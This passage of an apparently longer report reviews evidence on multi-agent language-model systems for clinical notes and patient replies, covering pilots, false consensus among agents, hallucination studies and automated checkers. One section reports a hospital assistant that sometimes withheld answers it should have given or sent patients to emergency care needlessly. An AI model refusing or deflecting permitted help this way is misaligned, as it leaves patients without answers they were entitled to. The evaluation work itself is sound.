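The physicians gave feedback on 100 summaries. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2, and rated 88 as harmless even without editing. They had chosen to use most of these summaries, so the feedback probably overstates the average quality of the drafts.

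One physician thought a summary could cause moderate harm, but independent reviewers saw no risk in it. The summary included the patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but omitted that the nine-day course of treatment was complete and that the tablets were preventive and for another condition. The next doctor could easily mistake the tablets for a continuation of the original treatment.

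Physicians believed the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the record system's logs showed a saving of at most three. Stanford switched the tool off in April 2026 so it could use a similar one from its record-system vendor. The pilot had no comparison group using single-prompt summaries, so it doesn't show whether the tool's extra steps helped on the ward.

### From benchmark to clinic

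Studies of multi-agent systems fall into three types, depending on who uses the output. In a benchmark, researchers score the output on fixed cases. In a simulation, people act out consultations. In real care, the output goes to a clinician treating a patient.

Most systems tested in 2026 are still at the benchmark stage. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports that using several agents instead of a single model to advise on stroke treatment cut the average hallucination rate from 33.6% to 20.6% and omissions from 38.5% to 24.5%. These are clear improvements, but the remaining error rates would be alarming in an emergency department.

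In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) also favour several agents over one when the workload is heavy. By contrast, *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* found that agent systems did only marginally better than plain models on medical questions and simulated diagnostic conversations.

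In *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, five clinicians compared health summaries based on 30 people's wearable data and laboratory results, without using them in care. They rated 65% of the summaries from a specialised agent as useful, compared with 30% of those from the underlying model. They also thought 15% could cause mild harm and 2% moderate to severe harm.

Google has since moved AMIE from text to video. *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) describes a randomised study with simulated consultations. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) reports that in the automatically graded pilot, the video version scored 81.7% for history taking and primary care physicians scored 72.5%, with overlapping confidence intervals. For diagnostic reasoning, the scores were 97.5% and 76.2%, respectively.

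| System | Design | Grade of evidence | Was a single-agent version tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues' ArchEHR-QA entry | Sequence with a panel | Benchmark | Only versions with some agents removed |
| g-AMIE | Monitor beside a drafter, then a sequence | Simulation | No |
| AMIE in the Boston clinic | One agent with five phases | Real care | Not applicable |
| MedAgentBrief | Sequence with a final check | Benchmark, then real care | In the benchmark only |

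The two studies in real patient care used the simplest designs, and neither had a control group. Hospitals do use agents for drafting, but *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that developers built each one for particular documents, such as emergency discharge summaries and assessments before anaesthesia. According to *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, many of the more advanced platforms are still used only in research, and the obstacles include the cost and delay of running several agents.

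Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger trial with Included Health, a US healthcare provider. Randomisation should give a much better idea of whether such a system helps real patients, but the researchers would have to test both single-agent and multi-agent systems to learn whether several agents work better than one.

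## Whether agreement between agents makes output more reliable

Suppose three agents read the transcript of the dizzy patient's visit and all three approve a note that says "ECG done today". A clinician who hears that three reviewers passed the note may well trust it more. That trust rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents make different errors, so one agent's mistake will look wrong to another.
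2. Agents check each other's statements against the source, here the transcript.
3. An agent that sees its mistake corrects it.
4. Therefore few errors survive, and agreement is a sign of accuracy.

Multi-agent debate, which Du and colleagues proposed in 2023 in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, relies on the same reasoning. They reported that debate among several copies of a model produced more factual answers than a single copy did. Medical researchers have since used the idea to build panels of simulated specialists.

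### Do agents make different errors?

If agents' errors are independent, voting works very well. Suppose three agents each get 10% of questions wrong, and a mistake by one says nothing about the others. The chance that at least two are wrong on the same question is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time and always make the same mistakes, their vote is also wrong 10% of the time, so two of the agents add cost without making the output more reliable.

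Language models' errors are partly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 general-knowledge and academic questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A panel of the best available models should therefore make fewer mistakes than a panel of weaker models, but a larger share of those mistakes will be unanimous.

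Shared errors also make agents less reliable at checking other agents' work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Majority voting can be less accurate than the best single model. In the legal benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison slightly favors the single model, because nobody knows which model is best until someone has marked the answers. Still, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14% of them.

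Agents that run on the same model, as g-AMIE's do, probably have even more errors in common. They still make some different errors, because their prompts differ and their output is partly random, but a system benefits from these differences only if it can tell which answer is right. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave 1,175 questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, once as a single agent and once as a chain of agents. The single agent got 389 right and the chain 337. The chain was right on 72 questions that the single agent missed, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have scored 461.

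### Do agents go back to the source?

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined how often agents reread the case to find out which of them is right. They ran six published multi-agent systems on six sets of medical questions, three in text and three about images such as scans and pathology slides. They ran each system with four models for each type of question. Each combination of system, model and question set was tested on 100 questions, for a total of 14,400 cases.

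The researchers first defined what counts as a failure of discussion. GPT-5.2 labelled the errors in 720 logs of agents' exchanges, and two clinical experts merged its labels into ten types of failure. Two experts then independently labelled several hundred more logs. Their agreement averaged 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, and they found no failures outside the ten types.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checked for these failures at set points in all 14,400 cases. Six clinicians tested this automated auditor by reviewing 400 of its verdicts, half of which flagged a failure. Three clinicians judged each verdict. The table shows three of the ten failures.

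| Failure | Definition | Share of cases | Flags that clinicians upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition of initial views | An agent restates earlier conclusions without adding or correcting anything | 98.42% | 17 of 20 |
| Authority bias | The agent that writes the conclusion accepts a view because of the speaker's role or style, without checking the case | 28.76% | 13 of 20 |
| Suppression of a correct minority view | An agent gives the correct view, but the conclusion follows an incorrect majority | 5.11% | 14 of 20 |

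Each percentage covers only the cases where that check applied, roughly 10,000 of the 14,400.

The 98% figure counts every case in which an agent repeats itself at least once. The rate per individual check was lower, at 86.89%. Repetition can be harmless if the question is easy and the first answer is right, because a reviewer then has little to add. But a clinician who reads that three agents agree should know that the second and third have usually restated the first opinion without re-examining the patient's data.

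In one pathology case, an agent chose the right answer but misread a label in the image as a surgical clamp. The other agents relied on this misreading, and the group agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. In another case, three specialist agents all chose option E, which a vote would have counted as unanimous, but they used incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The agent that wrote the conclusion called this a difference in terminology.

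Adding a reviewing agent sometimes helps. In a case about placing breathing tubes in patients aboard a helicopter, the reviewer pointed out that 30 attempts may be too few to dismiss two tubes that went into the oesophagus.

#### Titles and majorities

Authority bias is an odd failure here because all the agents in a system ran on the same model, so the one labelled "Radiologist" had no more training in radiology than the one labelled "Surgeon". In a case about a pelvic scan, two specialist agents kept answer A in the second round, but the concluding agent switched to B because the radiology agent had chosen it.

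The rate of authority bias depended heavily on the material and the model. It affected about 14% of cases with text questions and 44% of those with images. On text questions, it affected about 3% of cases with GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash, but 34% with the small model Qwen3-8B. Notes and replies are text, so a drafting system with a strong model may show this bias much less often than the overall rate suggests. The clinicians' verdicts also point to a lower overall rate, closer to 19% if they would uphold 13 in 20 of all the flags.

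Zhu and colleagues found authority bias in 35% of checks when agents first wrote a joint conclusion and in 69% by the third round. They interpret this as bias growing stronger as discussion continues. Selection may explain part of the rise, because some systems stop as soon as the agents agree, so only their disputed cases reach a third round.

The 5.11% rate for suppression of correct minority views is low partly because suppression can only happen when the agents disagree and the majority is wrong. The auditor flagged it in 17% to 19% of checks in the second and third rounds. In one brain scan, the radiology agent correctly saw enlarged ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain), but two other agents called them normal and the final conclusion matched theirs. Giving specialists more weight would sometimes overrule a correct majority, so looking at the scan again is a better way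 to settle a disagreement than relying on either specialty or a majority vote.

### Do fewer hallucinations survive?

Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, tested the conclusion of the argument directly. They compared a single model with three multi-agent designs:

- In the panel, a diagnostician, a pharmacist and a general fact-checker answer separately. A moderator keeps only the conclusions that at least two of them support.
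- In the debate, three agents answer, then read each other's answers and revise their own over two rounds. Another agent writes the final answer.
- In the layered design, three agents propose answers, three more write improved versions after reading the proposals, and a final agent merges the results.

Each system used the same model for every role. The researchers repeated the test with four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and the very small Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each system did three tasks of 200 items each.

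| Task | What the system had to do |
|---|---|
| MedExpQA | Answer multiple-choice medical exam questions |
| EHRNoteQA | Answer multiple-choice questions about a patient's discharge notes |
| MIMIC-DI | Find statements in a discharge summary that the account of the hospital stay doesn't support |

The systems also had to explain their answers, and the researchers checked the explanations for hallucinations. This is sensible, since a clinician may act on the explanation as well as the answer. An LLM judge, Google's Gemma 4, split each explanation into single claims and checked them against the patient's documents or, for exam questions, against an expert's explanation and a library of medical texts. The hallucination rate is the share of an explanation's claims that failed this check, averaged over all explanations.

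Two of the researchers labelled 350 items to test the judge. They agreed with each other only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.41 to 0.44), and the judge agreed with them slightly more. The absolute rates are therefore rough, but comparisons between systems should be more reliable because the same judge graded all of them.

Three multi-agent designs, four models and three tasks give 36 comparisons between a multi-agent system and a single model. The multi-agent system did better on the task in 23 of them. The hallucination rate changed clearly (the 95% confidence interval for the change excluded zero) in only 12. It fell in four comparisons, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, spread across the other three models. Chance alone would produce about two clear changes in 36 comparisons, so one or two of the 12 may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why the rate fell only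 with one model and rose only with the others.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of design. On exam questions, GPT-5.4-mini working alone had a hallucination rate of 15.3%, and Llama's was 29.7%. Adding agents changed either rate by at most about five percentage points. The panel lowered GPT-5.4-mini's rate to 13.1%, and debate raised Llama's to 35.1%.

The panel could also reduce one kind of hallucination while increasing another. With DeepSeek, it reduced the share of claims that contradicted the references from 5.6% to 4.9%, but raised the share that the references could neither confirm nor refute from 14.7% to 17.4%. Some of those extra claims may be true, since the reference library doesn't cover all of medicine, but a clinician would have more statements to look up.

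### Seven agents, or a better final agent

Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made a negligible difference to the hallucination rate in Jang and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.4-mini and Llama. On average, the rate rose by 0.5 percentage points on exam questions and fell by 0.2 on discharge notes. Only one of the 12 comparisons showed a clear change. If reviewing agents filtered out errors, adding more of them should have lowered the rate.

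Replacing a single agent had a much larger effect. The researchers kept the text from the first six agents in the layered design and changed only the agent that merged it. With Llama in every role, references contradicted 14.8% of the claims on exam questions. With GPT-5.4-mini as the final agent, the figure fell to 4.4%. The figure for GPT-5.4-mini alone was 4.2%, so leaving out the six Llama agents would have given much the same result.

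The opposite swap also lowered the contradiction rate. When Llama merged text from six GPT-5.4-mini agents, references contradicted only 3.1% of the claims. A weak final agent can do well if it is given good text. Llama's contradiction rate stayed very high only when Llama filled every role.

### Does a model fix the errors it can see?

In each of these designs, an agent has to read existing text and decide what to keep. Jang and colleagues suspected that some models do this better than others. When the judge had found errors in a single-model answer, they gave the model that wrote it a list of its false statements. For exam questions, they also told the model what evidence each statement contradicted, or that the references did not support it. The model then answered the question again.

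The table compares the effect of this feedback with the average effect of working in a multi-agent system. All figures are percentage-point changes in the hallucination rate, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Model | In a multi-agent system | After seeing its own errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | +0.2 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | +1.3 | −0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +1.7 | +0.3 |

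GPT-5.4-mini cut its contradicted claims by about half but its unverifiable ones by only a third. Llama did not measurably improve on anything. It removed most of the internal contradictions that the researchers pointed out but wrote new ones at about twice the rate of the other models, so revision by an agent like this can make a good draft worse.

The feedback probably looks more effective here than it is. The researchers re-ran only the answers in which the judge had found errors, and some of those errors presumably occurred by chance. A second attempt would tend to contain fewer errors even without feedback, and the study describes no re-run without feedback for comparison. Llama did not improve despite this advantage.

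Both columns rank the models in the same order. With four models, a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24, so the result is only suggestive. Jang and colleagues say it doesn't prove that skill at revising causes the benefit from collaboration. DeepSeek, for example, made good use of feedback but gained nothing on average from working with other agents.

One reason may be that the researchers gave each model a list of its errors. Agents in a real system have to find the errors first, unless a separate checker does it for them. Earlier research cited in the study found that models were worse at locating errors than at repairing them, and the agents in Zhu and colleagues' audit rarely seemed to look for errors at all.

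### Better answers for more computing

The strongest argument for collaboration between agents is that it often improves the answer. Jang and colleagues got their best result on every task from a multi-agent system. DeepSeek's accuracy on exam questions rose from 87.5% to 89.5%, and GPT-5.4-mini's score for finding unsupported statements in discharge summaries rose from 0.415 to 0.497 (a perfect score is 1). The second improvement is more relevant to clinical drafting, because checking agents are meant to find unsupported statements.

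The overall count of 23 out of 36 is weaker evidence than it looks. Thirty-six coin flips give 23 or more heads about 7% of the time, and these comparisons aren't independent, since three designs share each baseline. In Zhu and colleagues' accuracy results, the multi-agent systems beat the single model in 57 of 144 comparisons, tied in 17 and lost in 70. Most of the differences were small, and each comparison used at most 100 questions. Gains were more common where the single model had done poorly, but there were many exceptions.

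Multi-agent systems also use more computing power. In Jang and colleagues' study, the single system calls the model once, the panel four times and the layered design seven times. A single model might do just as well if it could use the same computing power on one attempt.

Tran and Kiela tested this objection by giving single-agent and multi-agent systems the same budget of "thinking tokens", the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. They compared one agent with five multi-agent designs on non-medical questions that require linking several facts. The table shows average accuracy across the models and question sets for the single agent and for debate, the most consistently strong of the five multi-agent designs.

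| Thinking budget | Single agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 tokens | 42.6% | 42.0% |

A budget of 100 tokens is too small for any useful reasoning. At every larger budget, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best.

#### Why passing messages can lose information

The researchers also offer a mathematical argument. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that agents write for each other on the basis of C. A standard theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, says that

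I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can't reveal more about the answer than the material their writers had. An agent that summarises the dizzy patient's chart for a colleague can leave out the low blood sodium, but it can't supply a sodium result that the chart lacks.

The theorem compares the best possible use of C with the best possible use of M, but real models don't make the best use of a long document. Tran and Kiela therefore damaged the text that the agents read. When they replaced 70% of it with random words, a chain of agents did clearly better than a single agent, but when they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent still did better. Hospital records, with their copied passages and routine detail, are probably more like the second case, although Tran and Kiela didn't test any.

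The theorem also matters less when the final agent can read the source as well as the messages, as it could in all of Jang and colleagues' designs. The messages add no facts about the patient, but they can draw attention to facts that the final agent would otherwise overlook. This may explain MedAgentBrief's gain in key facts over a single prompt, but the gain may instead have come from extra computing, since the test did not give both methods the same amount.

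### From exam questions to clinical notes

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions about diagnosis and medical knowledge. Agents can't vote on a note as easily as on a multiple-choice answer, because each agent would choose different facts and word them differently. The two tasks based on discharge documents are closer to clinical drafting, but neither required the system to write a note, a summary or a reply to a patient.

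Jang and colleagues also used small or mid-sized models and switched off their reasoning modes, which let a model think at length before answering. This may exaggerate the benefit of multi-agent systems, because discussion can partly replace the thinking that a single model would otherwise do. Zhu and colleagues left reasoning on and found that collaboration helped less often, but they also used different models and questions. Stronger models might revise better and gain more from working together. Task scores alone wouldn't be enough to identify the models that benefit, because DeepSeek beat GPT-5.4-mini on both sets of multiple-choice questions but didn't show the same fall in hallucinations.

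Jang and colleagues counted only what the explanations said, not what they left out, and this is the most serious gap for clinical notes. Omissions were by far the more common error in Asgari and colleagues' scribe notes. A panel could easily make omissions worse, because its moderator discards any point that only one specialist raises. If only the pharmacist agent mentions the dizzy patient's penicillin allergy, the moderator discards it, and the hallucination rate does not rise.

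## Automated checks before a clinician sees the text

Automated checks tend to work best when they compare one specific fact with a text, instead of having a model judge whether the whole note looks right. For example, a panel of agents can leave a patient's penicillin allergy out of a note because only one agent mentions it, but a checker with the allergy on its list can search the note for it.

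Software can reduce errors by preventing them or by detecting them in the finished draft. Prevention changes what the model receives or what it may write, for example by giving it the patient's medication list. In detection, a second model or another call to the same one checks the draft for errors, for example by comparing each drug in the note with that list.

There is much better evidence for detecting errors than for preventing them. Researchers can test a checker by planting errors in a text and counting how many it finds. To test a preventive measure, they have to run the same system with and without it, which few have done.

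### Preventing errors

The obvious measure is to give the model the patient's record. This would probably have prevented many of the names and dates that AI scribes invented in the census by Fox and colleagues, but nobody tested it by giving those scribes a record and recounting the errors. Retrieval has slightly more direct support from the Mayo Clinic's in-house drafting systems, which clinicians rated above Epic's tool, although different models or prompts may explain part of the difference in ratings.

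Another measure is to link each statement to the passage it came from. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization*, the model's drafts needed less editing than physicians' own summaries but contained more hallucinations. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the New York hospital group behind the study then linked every fact in an AI-written summary to its source.

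The study predates the links, so it can't show whether they helped. They should make checking faster because readers don't have to search the chart, but a link shows only that a related passage exists. The scribes that recorded a thumb splint as treatment could have linked it to the clinician's words "thumb spica", and a reader would have had to read further to see the clinician withdraw them. Omissions can't be checked this way, because there is no statement to attach a link to.

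A fixed output structure can make gaps visible. If a note must have an allergy field, and the model must write "N/A" when nobody discussed allergies, a clinician can quickly see that the conversation didn't cover them. g-AMIE's notes work this way, but its evaluation didn't compare them with notes written without fixed headings. Headings can also lead to fabrication, as when scribes filled in a physical examination section after a telephone call. Adding structure at an earlier stage can also make the results worse, as it did when Asgari and colleagues had a model break the transcript into separate facts before writing the note.

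#### Declining to draft

A model can also avoid errors by not answering. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, report on a Mayo Clinic assistant that answers patients' questions about their operations from approved educational material. The assistant is supposed to decline or redirect anything else, such as questions about insurance. Physicians reviewed 1,285 of its exchanges with 112 patients.

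Seventy-seven messages fell outside the assistant's scope, and it handled 44 of them properly. It engaged with the other 33 when it should not have, for example by giving information that its approved material didn't support. The physicians marked its responses to 324 of the remaining 1,208 messages as wrong. In some of these cases it held back when it should have helped, such as when it gave no answer because it hadn't found the relevant material or sent a patient to emergency care unnecessarily.

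This assistant talks directly to patients, so a needless refusal leaves a patient without an answer. Declining does much less harm in a drafting tool, because the clinician gets a blank reply and writes the message as they would have without the tool. A vendor could therefore set a drafting tool to decline fairly often. The Groningen hospital's ban on medical advice did not go as far, since the tool still produced a draft.

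### Checking a text claim by claim

One sentence of a discharge summary may contain four facts, three of them true. A checker that grades the whole sentence has to choose between passing the false fact and condemning the true ones. Claim-by-claim checking avoids this by splitting the text first. A well-documented example is VeriFact, a Stanford system that Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, tested on hospital-course summaries. It works in four steps:

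1. A language model rewrites the summary as short statements with one fact each.
2. The model does the same to the notes in the patient's record. The software stores these facts in a database with the type, author and time of each note.
3. For each statement in the summary, the software searches the database for facts with similar meaning or wording. Another model sorts the results by relevance, and the software keeps up to 50.
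4. An LLM judge compares the statement with those facts, labels it and gives a reason. "Supported" means that the record fully backs the statement. "Not Supported" means that the record contradicts it or backs only part of it, and "Not Addressed" means that the record doesn't mention it.

Chung and colleagues give the example of a summary for a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact split the summary into 30 statements and labelled 27 Supported. One statement gave worsening septic shock as the reason for his breathing tube. VeriFact labelled this Not Supported because, according to the nursing notes, staff had inserted the tube for a procedure and removed it soon afterwards. It labelled another statement, that he had arrived with vomiting, Not Addressed.

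A clinician can respond to each of these labels differently. A contradiction needs correcting, but an unmentioned fact may be either invented or something the clinician knows that nobody has written down yet.

The splitting step can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and said that together they showed no sign of various problems, including an infection around the eye. The model turned this into the claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye, even though that test doesn't examine the eye.

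#### How often VeriFact agrees with clinicians

The researchers tested VeriFact on 100 patients from an old intensive-care dataset. Each patient had two hospital-course summaries, one by the original clinician and one by Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which VeriFact also used for splitting and judging. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling the statements. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label became the answer key.

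On the model-written summaries, the best versions of VeriFact matched the key for 88.8% of single-fact statements and 92.7% of whole sentences. The final study appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025, and HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives the study's figure as 93.2%, compared with 88.5% for the highest agreement between clinicians. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the final dataset, which has 13,070 statements and covers judges from several model families.

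These numbers don't quite show that VeriFact checks facts better than a clinician. The 93.2% measures agreement with a majority vote, which reduces the effect of individual slips, while the 88.5% measures agreement between individual clinicians. A single clinician would probably also agree with the majority more often than with a colleague. VeriFact's figure is also presumably the best result from many settings, since the dataset lists 54 configurations.

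Overall agreement also depends mostly on easy cases, because the great majority of statements in the model-written summaries were supported. As with g-AMIE's guardrail, a checker could score well on this measure without finding any errors.

The clinicians themselves agreed much less about unsupported statements. When at least one of the three labeled a single-fact statement in a model-written summary Not Supported, their agreement was only 34%. This is about what you would get if one clinician usually chose that label and the other two agreed on a different one. No automated checker can match the clinicians' labels very reliably when they disagree this much.

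#### What VeriFact can't check

VeriFact's labels agreed more closely with the clinicians' when it retrieved more facts. The improvement had not levelled off at 50 facts, the most that the researchers' hardware allowed, so some wrong labels probably occur because the search misses the right note.

VeriFact did worse on summaries written by clinicians. Even with Not Supported and Not Addressed merged, it matched the key for only 79.2% of single-fact statements. The clinicians knew things from the ward and the bedside that weren't in the dataset. Chung and colleagues expect the same problem if a clinician edits a model's draft before the check, because the edits may add facts that aren't in the record yet. This is a good reason to run the check before the clinician edits the draft.

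The check also treats the record as true. If an old note contains a wrong diagnosis that a later note corrected, VeriFact may retrieve the old note and label a false statement Supported. For a patient who is new to the hospital, it will label much of an accurate summary Not Addressed. It only examines statements in the text, so it can't find omissions.

### A cycle of drafting, checking and correcting

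VeriFact hands its labels to a person or another program. Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, describe a system that acts on the labels itself. It has five agents:

1. A focus agent scores each sentence of the source and keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring ones.
2. A draft agent writes a summary from those sentences.
3. A detector agent looks for sentences in the summary that the full source doesn't support.
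4. A fix agent rewrites the flagged sentences.
5. A supervisor agent decides whether to run the detector and fix agents again.

The detector uses two signals. One is a language model's verdict on whether the source supports the sentence. The other comes from attention, the weights that a model gives to earlier words when it writes the next one. For each word of the summary, the system calculates

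grounding score = attention to the source ÷ attention to the source and to the summary so far.

The system averages this score over the sentence. A low score means the model was drawing mainly on its own earlier text and may have invented the content. The fix agent rewrites a sentence if either signal looks bad.

Attention alone would be a poor check, because a model can attend closely to the doctor's words "halve the dose" and still write "dose doubled". Catching that kind of error requires judging whether the source supports the sentence.

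The focus agent also uses attention. Its published formula adds up all the attention weights within a sentence and divides the total by the number of words and the number of attention heads (the parallel sets of weights in a model). In a standard model, each word's weights sum to one, so every sentence scores exactly one and the formula can't rank them. The software presumably does something slightly different. Either way, the fix agent receives only the sentences that the focus agent kept, so it can't restore an important fact that the focus agent dropped.

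The cycle ends when the average grounding score stops changing, when the detector flags nothing new, or after a maximum number of rounds. If the fix agent fails to repair a sentence and the detector flags it again, that flag doesn't count as new, so the cycle can stop with a known problem still in the text. A hospital using such a system would want it to show the clinician any remaining flags.

#### Results for AgenticSum

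Piya and Beheshti had a small Llama model grade summaries of hospital notes for hallucination from 1 (none) to 5 (severe). AgenticSum's summaries averaged 1.88, compared with 2.11 for those from a plain Llama-3.2-3B. On consultation summaries, the averages were 2.08 and 2.20, but AgenticSum's scores varied too much for the difference to mean much. Another system, ConTextual, scored higher for factual consistency on both datasets.

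Twenty-three human raters saw a much bigger difference when they compared a plain model's drafts with AgenticSum's revisions for three cases. Their average severity ratings were between 3.7 and 4.1 for the drafts and about 2 for the revisions. Depending on the case, 78% to 91% of raters identified the draft as the worse text.

Those three cases all began with drafts that contained hallucinations, so they show that the cycle can repair a bad draft but don't show how it affects an average one. At most eight of the raters had a medical degree. The researchers also found that the fix agent brought summaries closer to the wording of reference texts, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because a true statement can be worded differently. They acknowledge that the system does not address subtle omissions.

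Some models barely improve a text even when given a list of its errors, as the previous section explained. AgenticSum's targeted rewriting limits the damage such a model can do, because it is supposed to leave sound sentences unchanged.

### Checking draft replies against earlier ones

A reply to a patient can agree with every fact in the chart and still be wrong for the clinic, for instance by telling the patient to phone a desk that doesn't take such calls. To catch such errors, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, another Stanford group, built a checker and gave it examples of how the hospital's clinicians had answered similar messages (*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, 2025).

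Physicians and researchers first listed 37 types of error that a draft could contain. OpenAI's o3-mini then reviewed 1,000 messages with their drafts and final replies, and proposed new types where none fitted. A physician reorganised the results into 59 error codes in five groups: clinical reasoning, communication and readability, privacy and security, bias and stigmatisation, and accessibility.

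The checker first tests whether a draft contains an error. If it finds one, a second call to the model picks the codes that apply. For each message, the software also searches past exchanges for similar questions, matching the clinician, department and specialty where possible. It gives the model up to five of these questions with the clinicians' replies. A physician who reviewed the search results for 56 messages found about 86% of the retrieved exchanges helpful.

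To test the checker, a physician assigned error codes to 100 drafts. Chen and colleagues compared those codes with the ones the checker assigned when it had the past exchanges and when it did not.

| | Without past exchanges | With past exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with exactly the same codes as the physician's | 33% | 50% |
| Share of the physician's codes that the checker found (sensitivity) | 29.4% | 57.8% |
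| Share of the checker's codes that the physician had also assigned (precision) | 22.7% | 44.0% |

The past exchanges clearly helped, but even with them, the checker missed 43 of the 102 codes the physician assigned, and 75 of the 134 codes it assigned were ones the physician had not used. The 50% agreement also includes drafts in which both found no errors. The physician found none in 43 drafts, so the two may have agreed on the exact errors in as few as seven drafts.

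Some of the disagreement was over which kinds of problems to flag. The physician found communication problems in 16 drafts, while the checker flagged them in 32, or 37 without the past exchanges. The physician found clinical reasoning problems in 54 drafts, but the checker flagged only 36. A clinician using this checker would get many warnings about wording and too few about medicine. However, only one physician labelled the drafts, and another might have classified the problems differently.

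#### Why 57% is not an error rate

The physician found at least one error in 57 of the 100 drafts. Chen and colleagues had chosen the 100 partly by the checker's flags, taking equal numbers of drafts with and without a flag. In the full set of 1,570 messages, the checker flagged only 20% to 22%, so flagged drafts were heavily over-represented in the sample and 57% is not an estimate of the error rate across all of Stanford's drafts.

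This way of sampling also affects sensitivity, because the sample contains too few unflagged drafts, and any errors in those drafts are ones the checker missed. In everyday use, the checker would therefore probably find less than 57.8% of errors. Precision should be less affected, since it depends only on what the checker flagged.

#### A judge with approved answers

The Mayo Clinic's checker did far better. Collaco and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the surgical assistant's 1,285 exchanges using approved clinical guidance and explicit decision rules. Its choice among four categories matched the physicians' for 93.1% of exchanges. It caught 322 of the 357 responses that physicians considered wrong (90%) and also flagged 50 of the 928 they considered sound (5%).

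The task was easier in some respects than checking drafts for a clinician's inbox. All the questions were about operations, and the judge had the material that a correct answer should come from. Messages to a clinician can be about anything, and many have no approved answer. The researchers also refined the judge's rules on 132 invented questions before applying them to real ones, which is good practice and more than most hospitals will do.

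Most of the flags were correct because 28% of the responses were wrong. If only 5% were wrong and the judge performed equally well, 1,000 responses would contain 50 wrong ones. The judge would flag about 45 of those and about 51 sound responses, so more than half of its flags would be false alarms.

### Why LLM judges miss omissions

In their second paper, from August 2026, Fox and colleagues tested whether LLM judges can tell that something is missing from a note. They took consultation notes that they had repaired until each contained all the facts on a checklist from the transcript, then made flawed copies. The main test used 495 copies, 293 with one fact removed and 202 with one fact added or altered.

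They tried eight versions of a judge, which differed in three respects: whether the instructions mentioned completeness as well as faithfulness, whether the judge answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times. For each pair of notes, they asked whether the judge rated the flawed copy below the sound one:

paired score = share of pairs ranked correctly + ½ × share of ties.

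The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission, where 0.50 is chance. In the best result for omissions, the judge rated the flawed note lower in 43% of pairs, the same in 41% and higher in 16%.

A paired score doesn't measure how often a judge detects omissions in practice, where it gets one note with no complete copy to compare. Given single notes, the same judge flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones, no better than flagging notes at random. Two of the yes-or-no judges flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also about 32% of complete notes.

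Changing the instructions made little difference. The company where Fox and colleagues work sells a judge whose prompt includes the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not help, and telling the judge to report omissions raised its paired score only from 0.52 to 0.56. Software that automatically rewrote the prompts produced no improvement that held up on new consultations.

This is probably because an omission leaves no statement in the note to check. If the dizzy patient's note says "dose doubled", the judge can find what the doctor said about the dose and compare the two. If the note leaves out the penicillin allergy, nothing in it prompts the judge to check for one. Fox and colleagues cite a non-medical benchmark, AbsenceBench, in which models that were good at spotting inserted text were much worse at spotting deleted text, even when given the original.

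The extent of the problem depends partly on the model. Nearly all these results come from one OpenAI model with its reasoning switched off. The researchers repeated two of the designs with a Gemini model. One of them flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of complete notes, which is useful even though it missed about four in five of the notes with omissions.

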